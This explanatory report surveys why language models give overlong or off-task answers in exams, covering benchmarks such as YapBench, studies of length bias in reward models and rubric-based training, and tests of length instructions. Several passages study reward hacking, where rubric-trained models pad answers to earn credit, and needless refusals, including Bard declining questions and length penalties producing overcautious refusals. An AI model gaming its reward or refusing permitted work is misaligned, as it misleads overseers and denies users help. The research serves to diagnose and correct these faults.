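### Answers that miss the question

An answer that doesn't do what the question asks can lose marks whatever its length. The Open University, a British distance-learning university, describes several kinds of these answers in its guidance for staff. In one example, an AI is asked for the mean of eight numbers and explains how to calculate a mean without calculating it. A current model would probably get this question right, but it can still address the topic of a question and miss the instruction.

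According to the guidance, developers train many models not to offer opinions, which is a handicap when a question asks the student to take a side. In Stribling and colleagues' study, the ethics exam required a position, and GPT-4's essays often did not state a clear one. The professor found them generic and bland but still gave them a B and a B+.

Correct material from outside the course can lose more marks. In Walker and colleagues' Integration exam, GPT-4o averaged 53.8 and the students 66.8. The researchers found that GPT-4o had relied on results that mathematics students usually learn in their third year, whereas first-year students are expected to answer without them. The prompt said that the answer was for a UK university exam but didn't give the year of study or the syllabus. A student could add both in a sentence, but GPT-4o scored 81.4 in Real Analysis with the same prompt, compared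 with the students' 67.2.

The Open University also warns staff about excessive description and definitions. In its example, the question is about suitable formats for presenting research findings, and the AI answer lists and describes nine, some of them outside the course. The university compares this to a student who spots a favourite topic in an exam and writes down everything they know about it. It treats length out of proportion to the marks as a separate fault, such as a very long answer to a question that clearly needs a short one, or a very brief answer to a question worth many marks.

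The guidance also describes answers that miss the word limit in both directions, with over 100 words for a 50-word limit and under 700 words for a 1,000-word limit. If the student asks the model for its word count, the number is often wrong, which is unsurprising because the model keeps no running total. Some students copy the text into their work without checking. The guidance is based on what staff have seen and doesn't record how often each fault occurs or which models produce it.

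Needless refusals seem to have become rare in exam studies, at least for multiple-choice questions. Hultberg and colleagues three times got a reply from Bard that it was "not programmed to assist with that". *When AI models take the exam* tested five models on four medical course exams in 2025, and every model answered every question in both runs. Essay questions on sensitive subjects might produce more refusals.

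Researchers sometimes exclude failed answers from their results, which can make a model look more reliable than it would be for a student. Hultberg and colleagues left Bard's three refusals out of their word counts. They also left out all of LLaMA 2's answers because its app cut them off at about 200 words. The cutoff rarely prevented them from scoring its multiple-choice answers but caused more trouble on the harder problems. Walker and colleagues asked for eight answers to each mathematics question and used the first five complete ones, discarding the few that ended abruptly. These choices were reasonable for the studies' purposes, but a student who gets half a proof in an exam has to notice that it is incomplete and spend time asking again.

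No one seems to have published counts of off-task answers by model for an open-ended exam. The broadest related evidence is the Open University's *Developing robust assessment in the light of Generative AI developments*, which studied 59 questions of 17 types, from short answers to reflections on work. Its 43 markers received batches of eight scripts, three of them AI-generated. According to FE Week's *AI can pass almost all level 3 assessments, study finds*, one hallmark of the AI scripts was "not focusing on the question", but this was also common in weaker students' work.

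Poor focus rarely caused the AI scripts to fail, and they passed in 16 of the 17 question types. They failed only a role play in which students acted as consultants and had to apply specific tools from their course. That question had specific marking guidance, which the marker applied rigorously. Advance HE's *Assessment practices and student behaviours surrounding Generative AI* describes an earlier exercise with 90 computing scripts, in which every ChatGPT script for an undergraduate module scored above the 40% pass mark. A script can reach that mark even if it contains a good deal of irrelevant material.

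## Benchmarks of unnecessary length

Neither exam marks nor word counts show which words in an answer are unnecessary. Benchmark designers therefore choose questions for which they know in advance how much text is enough, but these questions are much simpler than most exam questions.

### How YapBench scores an answer

Borisov and colleagues released the benchmark YapBench in January 2026. Its 304 English prompts all call for a very short reply. Sixty are empty or unclear, such as a row of dots, "help" or "42", and need only a request for clarification or a brief acknowledgement. Another 126 ask for a single fact, such as the capital of Australia. The other 118 ask for one line of code or one command.

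For each prompt, the researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer as the baseline, meaning that removing any token should make the answer wrong or unclear. If they kept disagreeing about what was minimal, they rewrote or dropped the prompt.

A response's score is its excess length in characters, max(0, *L* − *B*), where *L* is the length of the response and *B* is the length of the baseline. The baseline for "Who wrote 1984?" is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters including the space. A 120-character reply that named Orwell and added a sentence about the novel would score 120 − 13 = 107. The researchers count characters because different companies' models split text into tokens differently. They exclude formatting symbols, and the reasoning trace if the service returns it separately.

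A model's overall score is the average of its median scores in the three categories. GPT-3.5 Turbo's medians were 18, 36 and 14 characters, which average 22.7. Using the median stops a few very long replies from dominating the score, so a model that usually adds ten words but occasionally adds five hundred would look concise, even though those few replies could cause the most trouble in an exam.

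### Results for 76 models

The results cover 76 entries, some of which are the same model with reasoning switched on or off. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest score, and GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.AI, had the highest. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in this selection:

| Model | Unclear prompts | Single facts | One-line code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
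| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

Models with similar overall scores can differ greatly by category. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast have almost the same total, but Claude's excess length came mostly from unclear prompts and Grok's from simple factual questions. A student with an exam full of one-fact questions would have had much less to read from Claude than from Grok.

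Most of these models write only slightly more than needed when giving a single fact. English words average about six characters, including the space, so GPT-5.2's 49.5 extra characters are about eight words, or two seconds of reading. GLM-4.5's 985.5 extra characters are about 164 words, or 41 seconds.

Individual replies can be much longer. Borisov and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3.2 who discovered penicillin, a question with a two-word answer. The reply has more than 350 words and takes about a minute and a half to read. It starts with praise for the question and Alexander Fleming's name, then covers the contaminated dish, the later work at Oxford, mass production and the Nobel Prize, and ends with a summary.

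Unclear prompts also drew long replies from several models. Given only "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about Douglas Adams, the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow and a baseball player's shirt number. Students sometimes send incomplete prompts, such as a student in Zheng and colleagues' study who asked about "this" without including the problem. A page of guesses would take that student longer to read than a one-line request for the missing text, and would still leave the question unanswered.

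Newer models tended to write slightly more. Among 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and overall score was 0.21, so date accounts for only about 4% of the variation. If there were no trend, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Clear exceptions include GPT-5.2, which had about half as much excess as the older GPT-4o.

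Switching on reasoning had no consistent effect on the visible answer. It barely changed the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it lowered DeepSeek V3.2's score from 426 to 215 and raised that of Alibaba's Qwen-Plus from 267 to 800.

These scores may not reflect what a student sees in an app. The researchers used a developer service, set the temperature to 0 where they could and sent no system prompt. Apps usually place a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions, before the user's message, and it could make the answers shorter or longer.

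### What the score leaves out

YapBench doesn't check whether an answer is correct. For example, "Aldous Huxley" would get a perfect score of 0 as an answer to "Who wrote 1984?" because it has 13 characters, the same as "George Orwell". This probably affects few of the results, since Borisov and colleagues chose questions that almost any chat model can answer.

Errors in the extra text don't count either. Asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly answered Mercury, then added that Pluto is larger than Mercury in diameter. Its own figures, 2,377 km for Pluto and 4,879 km for Mercury, contradict this. An examiner might give the mark for "Mercury" or withhold it because the answer contradicts itself. Either way, a student who read the whole reply would have to work out which part to believe.

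Setting a baseline takes some judgement, even for simple facts. For the freezing point of water in Celsius, one example in the paper uses the baseline "0°C" (three characters) and another uses "0" (one character). A two-character difference hardly matters, but the difference grows when questions need longer answers. If two teachers set the baseline for the five-mark kidney question at 40 and 60 words, a 70-word answer has 30 unnecessary words by the first baseline and 10 by the second.

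A benchmark for exam answers would need a baseline answer that earns full marks, and would have to mark each response before measuring its length. Otherwise a model could improve its score by leaving out points that earn marks. GPT-4 apparently left out such points when Stribling and colleagues told it to shorten its answers. YapBench includes no essays or explanations. Its developers plan to add prompts for which detail is useful, so that the benchmark doesn't reward models for being too brief.

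Another method, ConCISE, needs no baseline. Borisov and colleagues describe it as having language models write shorter versions of an answer and check whether they keep its meaning. This could work for essays, but it measures only how much a text can be shortened. An answer full of facts about kidney anatomy might be hard to shorten even if none of them were relevant to the question.

### Verbosity compensation

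Researchers can also use benchmarks with very short answers to compare the accuracy of long and short responses. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, gave 14 models questions whose reference answers had at most three words. The questions covered research papers, books, film scripts, encyclopaedia articles and general academic subjects. The researchers told the models to answer "as concisely as possible", in a single phrase if they could, and counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose.

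The unnecessary text is called verbosity compensation, by analogy with people who talk more when they are unsure. Some responses repeated the question or added details and formatting. Others were vague, such as "It is very large" when the question asked for a dataset's size and the correct answer was 3,029. Others listed several possibilities, such as "Pig, donkey, rabbit" for a question about costumes whose correct answer was "Bunny costumes".

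All 14 models gave unnecessarily long answers on all five datasets. Llama 3 70B did so least often, in 13.6% of its responses, while GPT-4o averaged 29.4%. The paper's abstract reports 50.4% for "GPT-4", but this is GPT-4o's rate on the questions about books and film scripts. The body of the paper reports 74% for Mistral 7B, although its rates on the five datasets average 54%.

Verbose responses were usually less accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy as recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. This measure favours longer responses, since more words give more chances of a match. Even so, recall averaged 12 percentage points lower for verbose responses. On questions about research papers, it averaged 62.8% for concise responses and 42.4% for verbose ones. There were exceptions, including Claude 3 Haiku, whose verbose responses scored 9 points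 higher on one dataset.

The researchers also measured uncertainty in four models. For the three open models, they used perplexity, which is higher when a model gives lower probabilities to the words it writes. For the closed model, they measured how much its answers differed when they asked the same question repeatedly. Uncertainty rose with answer length in all four models.

The proposed explanation starts with the first token. If the model assigns a high probability to the right answer, decoding picks it and the response can end there. If the probabilities are spread over many candidates, a safe opening such as "The average" may be more probable than any single answer. A sentence can't end after "The average", so the response gets longer. This fits how decoding works, but the evidence is a qualitative look at examples.

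Harder questions could also produce the whole pattern, since they lead to both more hedging and more mistakes. In that case, making the model write less wouldn't make it more accurate. Length could still be a useful warning. Zhang and colleagues passed a question to a stronger model whenever a weaker one gave a verbose response. With Mistral 7B and GPT-4o, this cut the rate of verbose responses to 16%, lower than either model's own rate. A student could do the same with a second chat model, but would have to enter the question again.

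### Needless calculation

In maths, the extra text can introduce mistakes. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, took school word problems, removed the final question and asked instead for a number already in the text. In one problem, a large pizza has 16 slices and a small one has 8, and the new question is how many slices a large pizza has. Llama 2 70B repeated that a large pizza has 16 slices, but then calculated that two pizzas of each size have 48 slices and gave 48 as its answer.

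The resulting dataset, GSM8K-Zero, has 2,978 questions. None should need arithmetic, so Chiang and Lee counted a response as redundant if it contained a mathematical operator such as × or =.

| Model | Responses with calculation | Accuracy without calculation | Accuracy with calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 47.1% | 96.6% | 60.7% |
| Claude 2 | 74.7% | 98.8% | 84.8% |
| PaLM | 29.2% | 40.9% | 40.6% |
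| Llama 2 70B | 80.3% | 87.7% | 46.3% |

GPT-4 included calculations in 11.7% of its responses. Its accuracy was 100% only because the researchers had used it to filter the questions and discarded any it got wrong.

PaLM, an older Google model, often gave its answer first and calculated afterwards, so a slip in the arithmetic couldn't change the answer. Calculation may have lowered the other models' accuracy because, when the working comes first, an error can carry through to the final line. A student can get the answer from the first line of a response like PaLM's, whereas the pizza response mentions the right number only in passing and ends with the wrong one.

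Some of the gap comes from faulty questions. Chiang and Lee checked 250 by hand and estimated that about 15% of the dataset is invalid, for example because a question does need calculation. A model that calculates on such a question may be right and still get no credit. Faulty questions could explain the whole gap for Claude 2 but not for ChatGPT, since about 70% of the questions ChatGPT got wrong in the sample were valid.

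The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt allowing the model to skip the reasoning if the question was simple. Llama 2 70B's rate of needless calculation fell from 80.3% to 54.4%, and its accuracy rose from 54.5% to 73.3%. ChatGPT's rate fell from 47.1% to 25.7%, but its accuracy rose by only 4 points. The questions stayed the same, so their difficulty can't explain these gains. The calculation probably caused some of the errors, although the new sentence may also have helped by hinting that the question was easy.

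These models date from 2023, and current ones make far fewer arithmetic mistakes. Unnecessary working still takes time to read, and Chiang and Lee found it hard to locate the answer in some of the long responses. They suspect that length bias in post-training encourages models to include such working.

### Length and correctness in newer models

A study of newer models found almost no relation between length and correctness. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 169 multiple-choice questions. The median length was 280 tokens for correct responses and 256 for incorrect ones. The effect size, Cliff's δ, was 0.04, which means that a randomly chosen correct response would be longer than a randomly chosen incorrect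 one about 52% of the time. When all the models first received the same report of relevant evidence, the medians were 660 tokens for correct responses and 668 for incorrect ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

This exploratory analysis pooled very different models. If the stronger models also write more, pooling them could hide a tendency for each model's wrong answers to be longer than its right ones. But a student who sees one answer from one model can't use a difference between 280 and 256 tokens to judge whether that answer is right.

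Research on maths problems has found much stronger links between length and correctness, mostly in text that includes the model's working. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compared right and wrong responses to the same problem, which removes the effect of difficulty. For two small reasoning models, wrong responses averaged about 5,500 and 5,900 tokens longer than right ones. Repetition loops may explain part of this gap, since a response that repeats itself until it reaches the token limit is very long and wrong.

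*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared right and wrong responses from the same model on a set of competition maths problems. Length alone identified the right response in 84% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model. It worked as well for models without reasoning training as for those with it. But length transferred to other benchmarks worse than any other signal in the study, since what counts as long for an algebra problem may not be long for a history question.

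The pattern also differs between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's responses to maths problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% among fairly short responses and was 44.4% in the longest group. The drop was much smaller for QwQ, another reasoning model, which normally writes long traces. Across four benchmarks in *U-Space* (2026), the median incorrect trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one. However, the lengths overlapped too much to judge whether a single answer was correct from its length.

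Longer responses are sometimes more accurate. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 on the longest quarter, though correlations across the models were weak. Developers can also increase length and accuracy together. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's report on its small models, describes adding long worked solutions to a chat model's training data. The model's science and maths scores improved, but its answers became full of second thoughts and backtracking.

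These findings are easier to reconcile if models write long working for different reasons on different tasks. On a hard maths problem, a model may try one approach after another, so a long trace can mean that none has worked. A radiology question mostly tests whether the model knows the answer, and the length of the explanation may depend more on the model's usual style.

### Reading a long answer as confidence or doubt

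People tend to take length as a sign that an answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants read explanations of different lengths and judged how likely the model's answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence.

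A student should resist that reaction, since none of the evidence supports trusting an answer because it is long. There is better evidence for treating length as a sign of doubt, but mostly for one-phrase answers and maths, and even there it can be a weak sign. On the academic questions in Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's recall was 81% when it was concise and 68% when it was verbose, so most of its verbose answers were probably still right, and a student who discarded them all would lose more marks than they saved.

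The warning is more useful when the student knows what length to expect. A student who has asked for a single phrase ten times and received one each time has some reason to check the eleventh answer if it runs to three paragraphs. With a five-mark explanation, the student has no such baseline, and the model might have written 400 words whether or not it was sure of the facts.

Most of a reasoning model's working may be hidden, so an unusually long wait could be a better clue than a long answer, though still a weak one. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent relation between changes in the length of a model's reasoning and changes in its confidence, and a busy server can also cause a delay. In an exam, a student would usually learn more by checking one key fact against the course notes than from either the wait or the word count.

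## Training experiments on why models write long answers

Chiang and Lee suspected that models add needless working because of length bias, a tendency of people, AI judges or reward models to rate longer answers higher regardless of quality. Training experiments confirm that length bias exists and can make a model's answers longer. But several newer reward models give padded answers lower scores, so length bias explains long answers better for some models than for others.

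### From comparisons to longer answers

In post-training, people or AI judges pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to score answers from these choices, and the chat model is trained to score higher. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that the score reduces everything people value in an answer to one number. Training therefore tends to amplify surface features that go with high scores, such as length, formatting and an authoritative tone. AI judges are cheaper than people, but the reward then reflects their biases.

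Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

Here *a* and *b* are the scores of answers A and B, and equal scores give 50%. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in length, and the longer one wins 60% of the time. The reward model fits those choices best if it scores the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. The chat model can then gain 0.41 of reward in training by adding words without improving the content.

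A mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. Training usually includes a penalty, with strength *β*, for moving away from the original model. If training is carried to its limit, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/*β*), a standard result given in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the original model wrote the short and long versions equally often. If *β* is 1, a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of the long version makes it 1.5 times as likely as the short one, which matches the raters' 60%. If *β* is 0.1, the ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the model writes the long version 98% of the time. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same limit. Real training usually stops short of it.

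The 60% is invented, but real figures are close. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate that always choosing the longer answer agrees with about 57% of human choices in two large collections of comparisons. This figure doesn't measure a preference for padding alone, because the longer answer may often have been better.

In the best-known early demonstration, *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained models on three sets of comparisons and found that most of the rise in reward came from longer answers. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, they still got most of the improvement over the starting model. However, an AI judge measured that improvement, and the judge's own bias toward long answers may account for part of it.

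Singhal and colleagues also balanced the comparisons so that longer answers did not win more often. According to Lamparth and colleagues' review, this cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to −0.13 on one dataset of answers to web questions. But the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The reward model may have learned little from that dataset except length, or length may have been a useful clue because the longer answers often were better.

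### Tests of newer reward models

Rewriting an answer to make it longer gives a cleaner test of length than comparing answers that differ in many ways. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a wordy version of an answer and then rewrite that version back into a plain one. Both versions had been rewritten, so the side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out. The researchers tested four open reward models and three AI judges on 100 such pairs, and three people compared the versions in each pair.

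The models preferred the wordy version 60.1% of the time. This happens to match the invented example, but it doesn't imply a reward gap of 0.41, because the percentage shows only how often the wordy version scored higher, not by how much. The models chose the version with list formatting much more often, 89.5% of the time. Across length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, they disagreed with the majority of the human raters in 39.4% of comparisons. The AI judges differed from people most on length and vagueness.

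In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether padding a correct answer affects a reward model's ability to recognise it. They collected a wrong and a correct solution to each of a set of school maths problems. The wrong solutions averaged 184 words and the correct ones 171. They then had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, expand the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model should score the correct solution above the wrong one as often after the expansion as before it.

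None of the five reward models did. The first two columns of figures in the table show how often each model ranked the correct solution higher. The last two show correlations between length and score. Fein and colleagues measured the first correlation across the varied prompts of the RewardBench2 benchmark, and Lamparth and colleagues measured the second among 64 answers to the same prompt.

| Reward model | Correct solution wins, concise | Correct solution wins, verbose | Length correlation, mixed prompts | Length correlation, same prompt |
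|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 |

DeBERTa, from 2023, shows the classic length bias. It scored 83.7% mostly by picking the longer solution, which was usually the correct one in this test. When the two solutions were about the same length, it did no better than chance.

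The four newer models did the opposite. Padding lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy by 25 percentage points, to only slightly better than chance. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. The padded text may also have been worse, since a small model wrote it and could have introduced mistakes. But even clumsy padding shouldn't make a correct solution lose to a wrong one. The test included no padded wrong solutions, so it can't show whether padding would have lowered their scores just as much.

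Across mixed prompts, all four models still give longer answers higher scores, so the newer ones haven't simply switched to preferring short answers. Some of this correlation probably reflects the prompts, since those that need long answers may also tend to draw high scores. The same-prompt correlations are more relevant to training, which compares different answers to one prompt. They are small for the newer models, and one is negative.

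A reward model could plausibly give higher scores to slightly more detailed answers and still penalise a 477-word solution to a school maths problem. Lamparth and colleagues review other work which found that reward levels off as answers grow beyond roughly 100 tokens. If so, the simple account that every extra sentence raises the reward fits DeBERTa much better than its successors.

There is less evidence on how newer reward models affect a chat model's answers. When Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small chat model, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, its average answer grew only from 192 to 204 tokens. But they capped answers at 256 tokens during training, which left little room for growth. Leading developers generally keep their reward models private, so results from open ones can't directly explain why particular commercial models wrote so much on YapBench.

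### Whether longer answers earn their reward

The main objection to blaming length bias is that longer answers often contain more information, so people may be right to prefer them. Two studies that Lamparth and colleagues review support this. In one, rewards rose with length when the added text was informative. In the other, two methods of reducing length bias more than doubled a reward model's errors on prompts where people had preferred the longer answer.

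Even controlled rewriting doesn't fully separate length from information. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, the plain answer says in 10 words that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The wordy version has 41 words, mostly inflated phrasing. But it also mentions cortisol and suggests at least 30 minutes of aerobic exercise a day, so a reader who wanted practical advice might reasonably prefer it.

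DeBERTa's results are harder to explain this way. The longer solution explained the same correct answer in more detail, but DeBERTa couldn't identify that answer as correct in the first place. Fein and colleagues also removed the part of the reward model's internal state that distinguished verbose solutions from concise ones. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions dropped from 83.7% to 46.6%, so its earlier accuracy had depended on length.

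Training with rubrics tests the objection in a setting much like exam marking. An AI verifier checks each answer against a list of criteria for that prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. Suppose a rubric for the kidney question has five equally weighted points and the model's answer covers three, so the reward is 0.6. If the model adds 300 words about hormones and anatomy and happens to cover a fourth point, the reward rises to 0.8. Unless a criterion asks for brevity or relevance, the other 290 or so words don't lower the reward.

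Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including content, and answers that met more of those criteria tended to be longer. AI judges then compared answers from before and after training without seeing the rubrics. The trained model's answers scored higher only for completeness, by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, and lower for factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checking in training, notes that these judges preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts, even though training used a strong verifier.

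The longer answers contained more of the content the rubrics rewarded, but the judges still rated most of them worse. This evidence is limited because it comes from single training runs and AI judges, which have their own biases. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the strong verifier kept improving until the end of training. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, so it may reward completeness in the same way.

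A weak verifier also credited answers for criteria they didn't meet. When GPT-4o mini was the verifier on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models rose from 39% to 65% during training. In about a fifth of the wrongly credited criteria across all runs, the answer matched the broad topic but missed the specific claim. Training on such credits could encourage a model to write about an exam question's topic instead of answering the question.

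### Penalising length during training

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each token in the answer. Lamparth and colleagues used the formula *R* − *λn*/100, where *R* is the reward model's score, *n* is the number of tokens and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. With *λ* at 8, an answer that is 50 tokens longer than another needs a score 4 points higher to receive the same reward after the penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B four times at each of three settings.

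| | No penalty | *λ* = 4 | *λ* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on short factual questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The larger penalty shortened answers by 34 tokens, or about 26 words, which saves roughly six seconds of reading. But the model's accuracy on the short factual questions fell by 15 percentage points, and it became slightly more confident. The 95% confidence interval for that accuracy with the penalty is wide, from 29% to 52%, but lies entirely below the figure without a penalty. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the drop.

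Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for this effect, in which blocking one way to earn reward pushes training towards another. They suggest that the penalty removed hedges such as "I think". Hedges use up tokens, and reward models already tend to score them lower. In Fein and colleagues' tests, putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers reduced reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Removing hedges explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, because deleting "I think" doesn't make a right answer wrong. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test the mechanism directly, and larger models may respond differently.

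For a student, this side effect could be worse than padding, which wastes time but is easy to see, because a short, confident mistake is easy to copy. A length penalty can also encourage needless refusals. In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues with three other models, a penalised model's quality still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was overcautious refusals. They give examples but don't compare the rate of refusals with and without the penalty.

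Overcorrecting for length can also make answers too short. In a study by Bu and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues review, training on length-balanced comparisons cut the average answer from 198 tokens to 125. An AI judge preferred these answers to those from ordinary training in 25% of cases and ranked them lower in 45%.

### Removing length from the reward

Other methods correct the reward model and leave the chat model's training unchanged. Bharadwaj and colleagues added comparisons in which the losing answer was artificially padded. This reduced the reward models' disagreement with human judgements on length by 3.4 percentage points and hardly changed their scores on a general benchmark. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery, because the method overcorrected there. The researchers didn't train a chat model with the corrected reward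 models, so the effect on actual answers is unknown.

Another approach estimates how reward rises with length across many answers and subtracts that trend. Lamparth and colleagues tested one such method on five reward models. Across all prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04, but among answers to the same prompt, the average correlation grew slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

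For example, suppose a reward model scores answers to both one-mark and twenty-mark exam questions. A single length correction might remove the overall tendency for longer answers to score higher, but take too much off the scores of long essays and too little off those of padded one-mark answers. A correction that works on average across the exam may therefore not help a student reading the answer to one question.

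To find a direction associated with length, Fein and colleagues take the reward model's average internal state for verbose correct solutions and subtract the average for concise ones. They then remove that direction from the internal state before the model computes a score. This raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%, with almost no change on concise ones. Across the five reward models, it reduced the average same-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04.

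They then used each corrected reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to each prompt. On general prompts, the corrected model's choices beat the uncorrected model's more than half the time for four of the five reward models. The corrected AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices won only 46.2% of the time, even though it had improved on the maths test. On maths problems, the average accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method avoids the large losses caused by the length penalty, but picking from ready-made answers puts much less optimisation pressure on a reward model than training does.

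A third design gives the reward model two outputs, one trained to track length and the other trained not to. ODIN, from 2024, discards the length output and trains the chat model on the other. Its developers reported that it produced better answers than ordinary training at the same length, but Bu and colleagues found no advantage when they reimplemented it. They kept the length output and let the reward model learn how much weight to give it for each prompt. The resulting chat model's answers averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 after ordinary training. An AI judge chose its answers 37% of the time and those of the ordinarily trained model 28%.

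Of these methods, prompt-dependent weighting suits exams best, because extra detail can be useless for a one-mark question and necessary for an essay. But the result comes from a single training run, and nobody checked whether the weights would vary with the marks available. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reducing reward biases and found that none had measured enough side effects to rule out substitution.

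Developers can also adjust for length when they compare finished models. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, a widely used comparison by an AI judge, estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. This reduces the incentive to climb the rankings by writing more, but it doesn't make the answers shorter. The correction is incomplete. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which the same model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length it was asked for.

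### Developers' policies and the reader's deadline

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, calls for thorough but efficient answers because redundant text wastes developers' money and the time users spend waiting and reading. It also favours detailed, informative answers, so the model has to balance the two. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI gave developers a verbosity setting that controls the usual amount of detail, with low, medium and high levels, but a student using an ordinary chat app may not have access to it.

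None of the training signals in these experiments includes a reader's deadline. Raters choose the better answer without a time limit, and rubrics count the points covered. A length penalty comes closest, but it is the same for 100 tokens whether the reader has six minutes or an afternoon. In principle, raters could compare answers under an exam's time limit, or a reward could subtract the estimated reading time from a stated budget. Without such a signal, the model can learn how much people usually want to read, but a student with six minutes has to put the limit in the prompt.

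## Tests of whether models obey length instructions

Models usually stay under a maximum length set in the prompt, but they seldom hit an exact word count. Vague requests such as "be brief" have less predictable effects. Most of the tests used essays, summaries and how-to questions rather than exam papers, though several of the lengths they set are close to those of exam answers.

### Exact targets and caps in LIFEBench

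*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these tests. It contains 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. They are 120 open questions, 120 pieces of creative or technical writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 long documents to summarise. The researchers combined each task with ten lengths, doubling from 16 words to 8,192, and with three kinds of instruction ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"). They gave the resulting 10,800 prompts to 26 models. For the Chinese tasks, they counted characters instead of words.

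The benchmark uses two formulas. The first is the length deviation, the size of the miss as a fraction of the target:

*D* = (*L* − *T*) / *T*

Here *L* is the length of the answer and *T* is the target. The second turns the deviation into a score out of 100. For an exact target, it is

100 · e^(5*D*) if the answer is too short, and 100 · e^(−2*D*) otherwise.

If a question asks for exactly 50 words, an answer of 100 words has a deviation of 1 and scores 100 · e^(−2), or about 13.5. An answer of 25 words has a deviation of −0.5 and scores 100 · e^(−2.5), or about 8.2. Small misses also lower the score a lot. An answer of 55 words scores about 82, and one of 45 words scores about 61.

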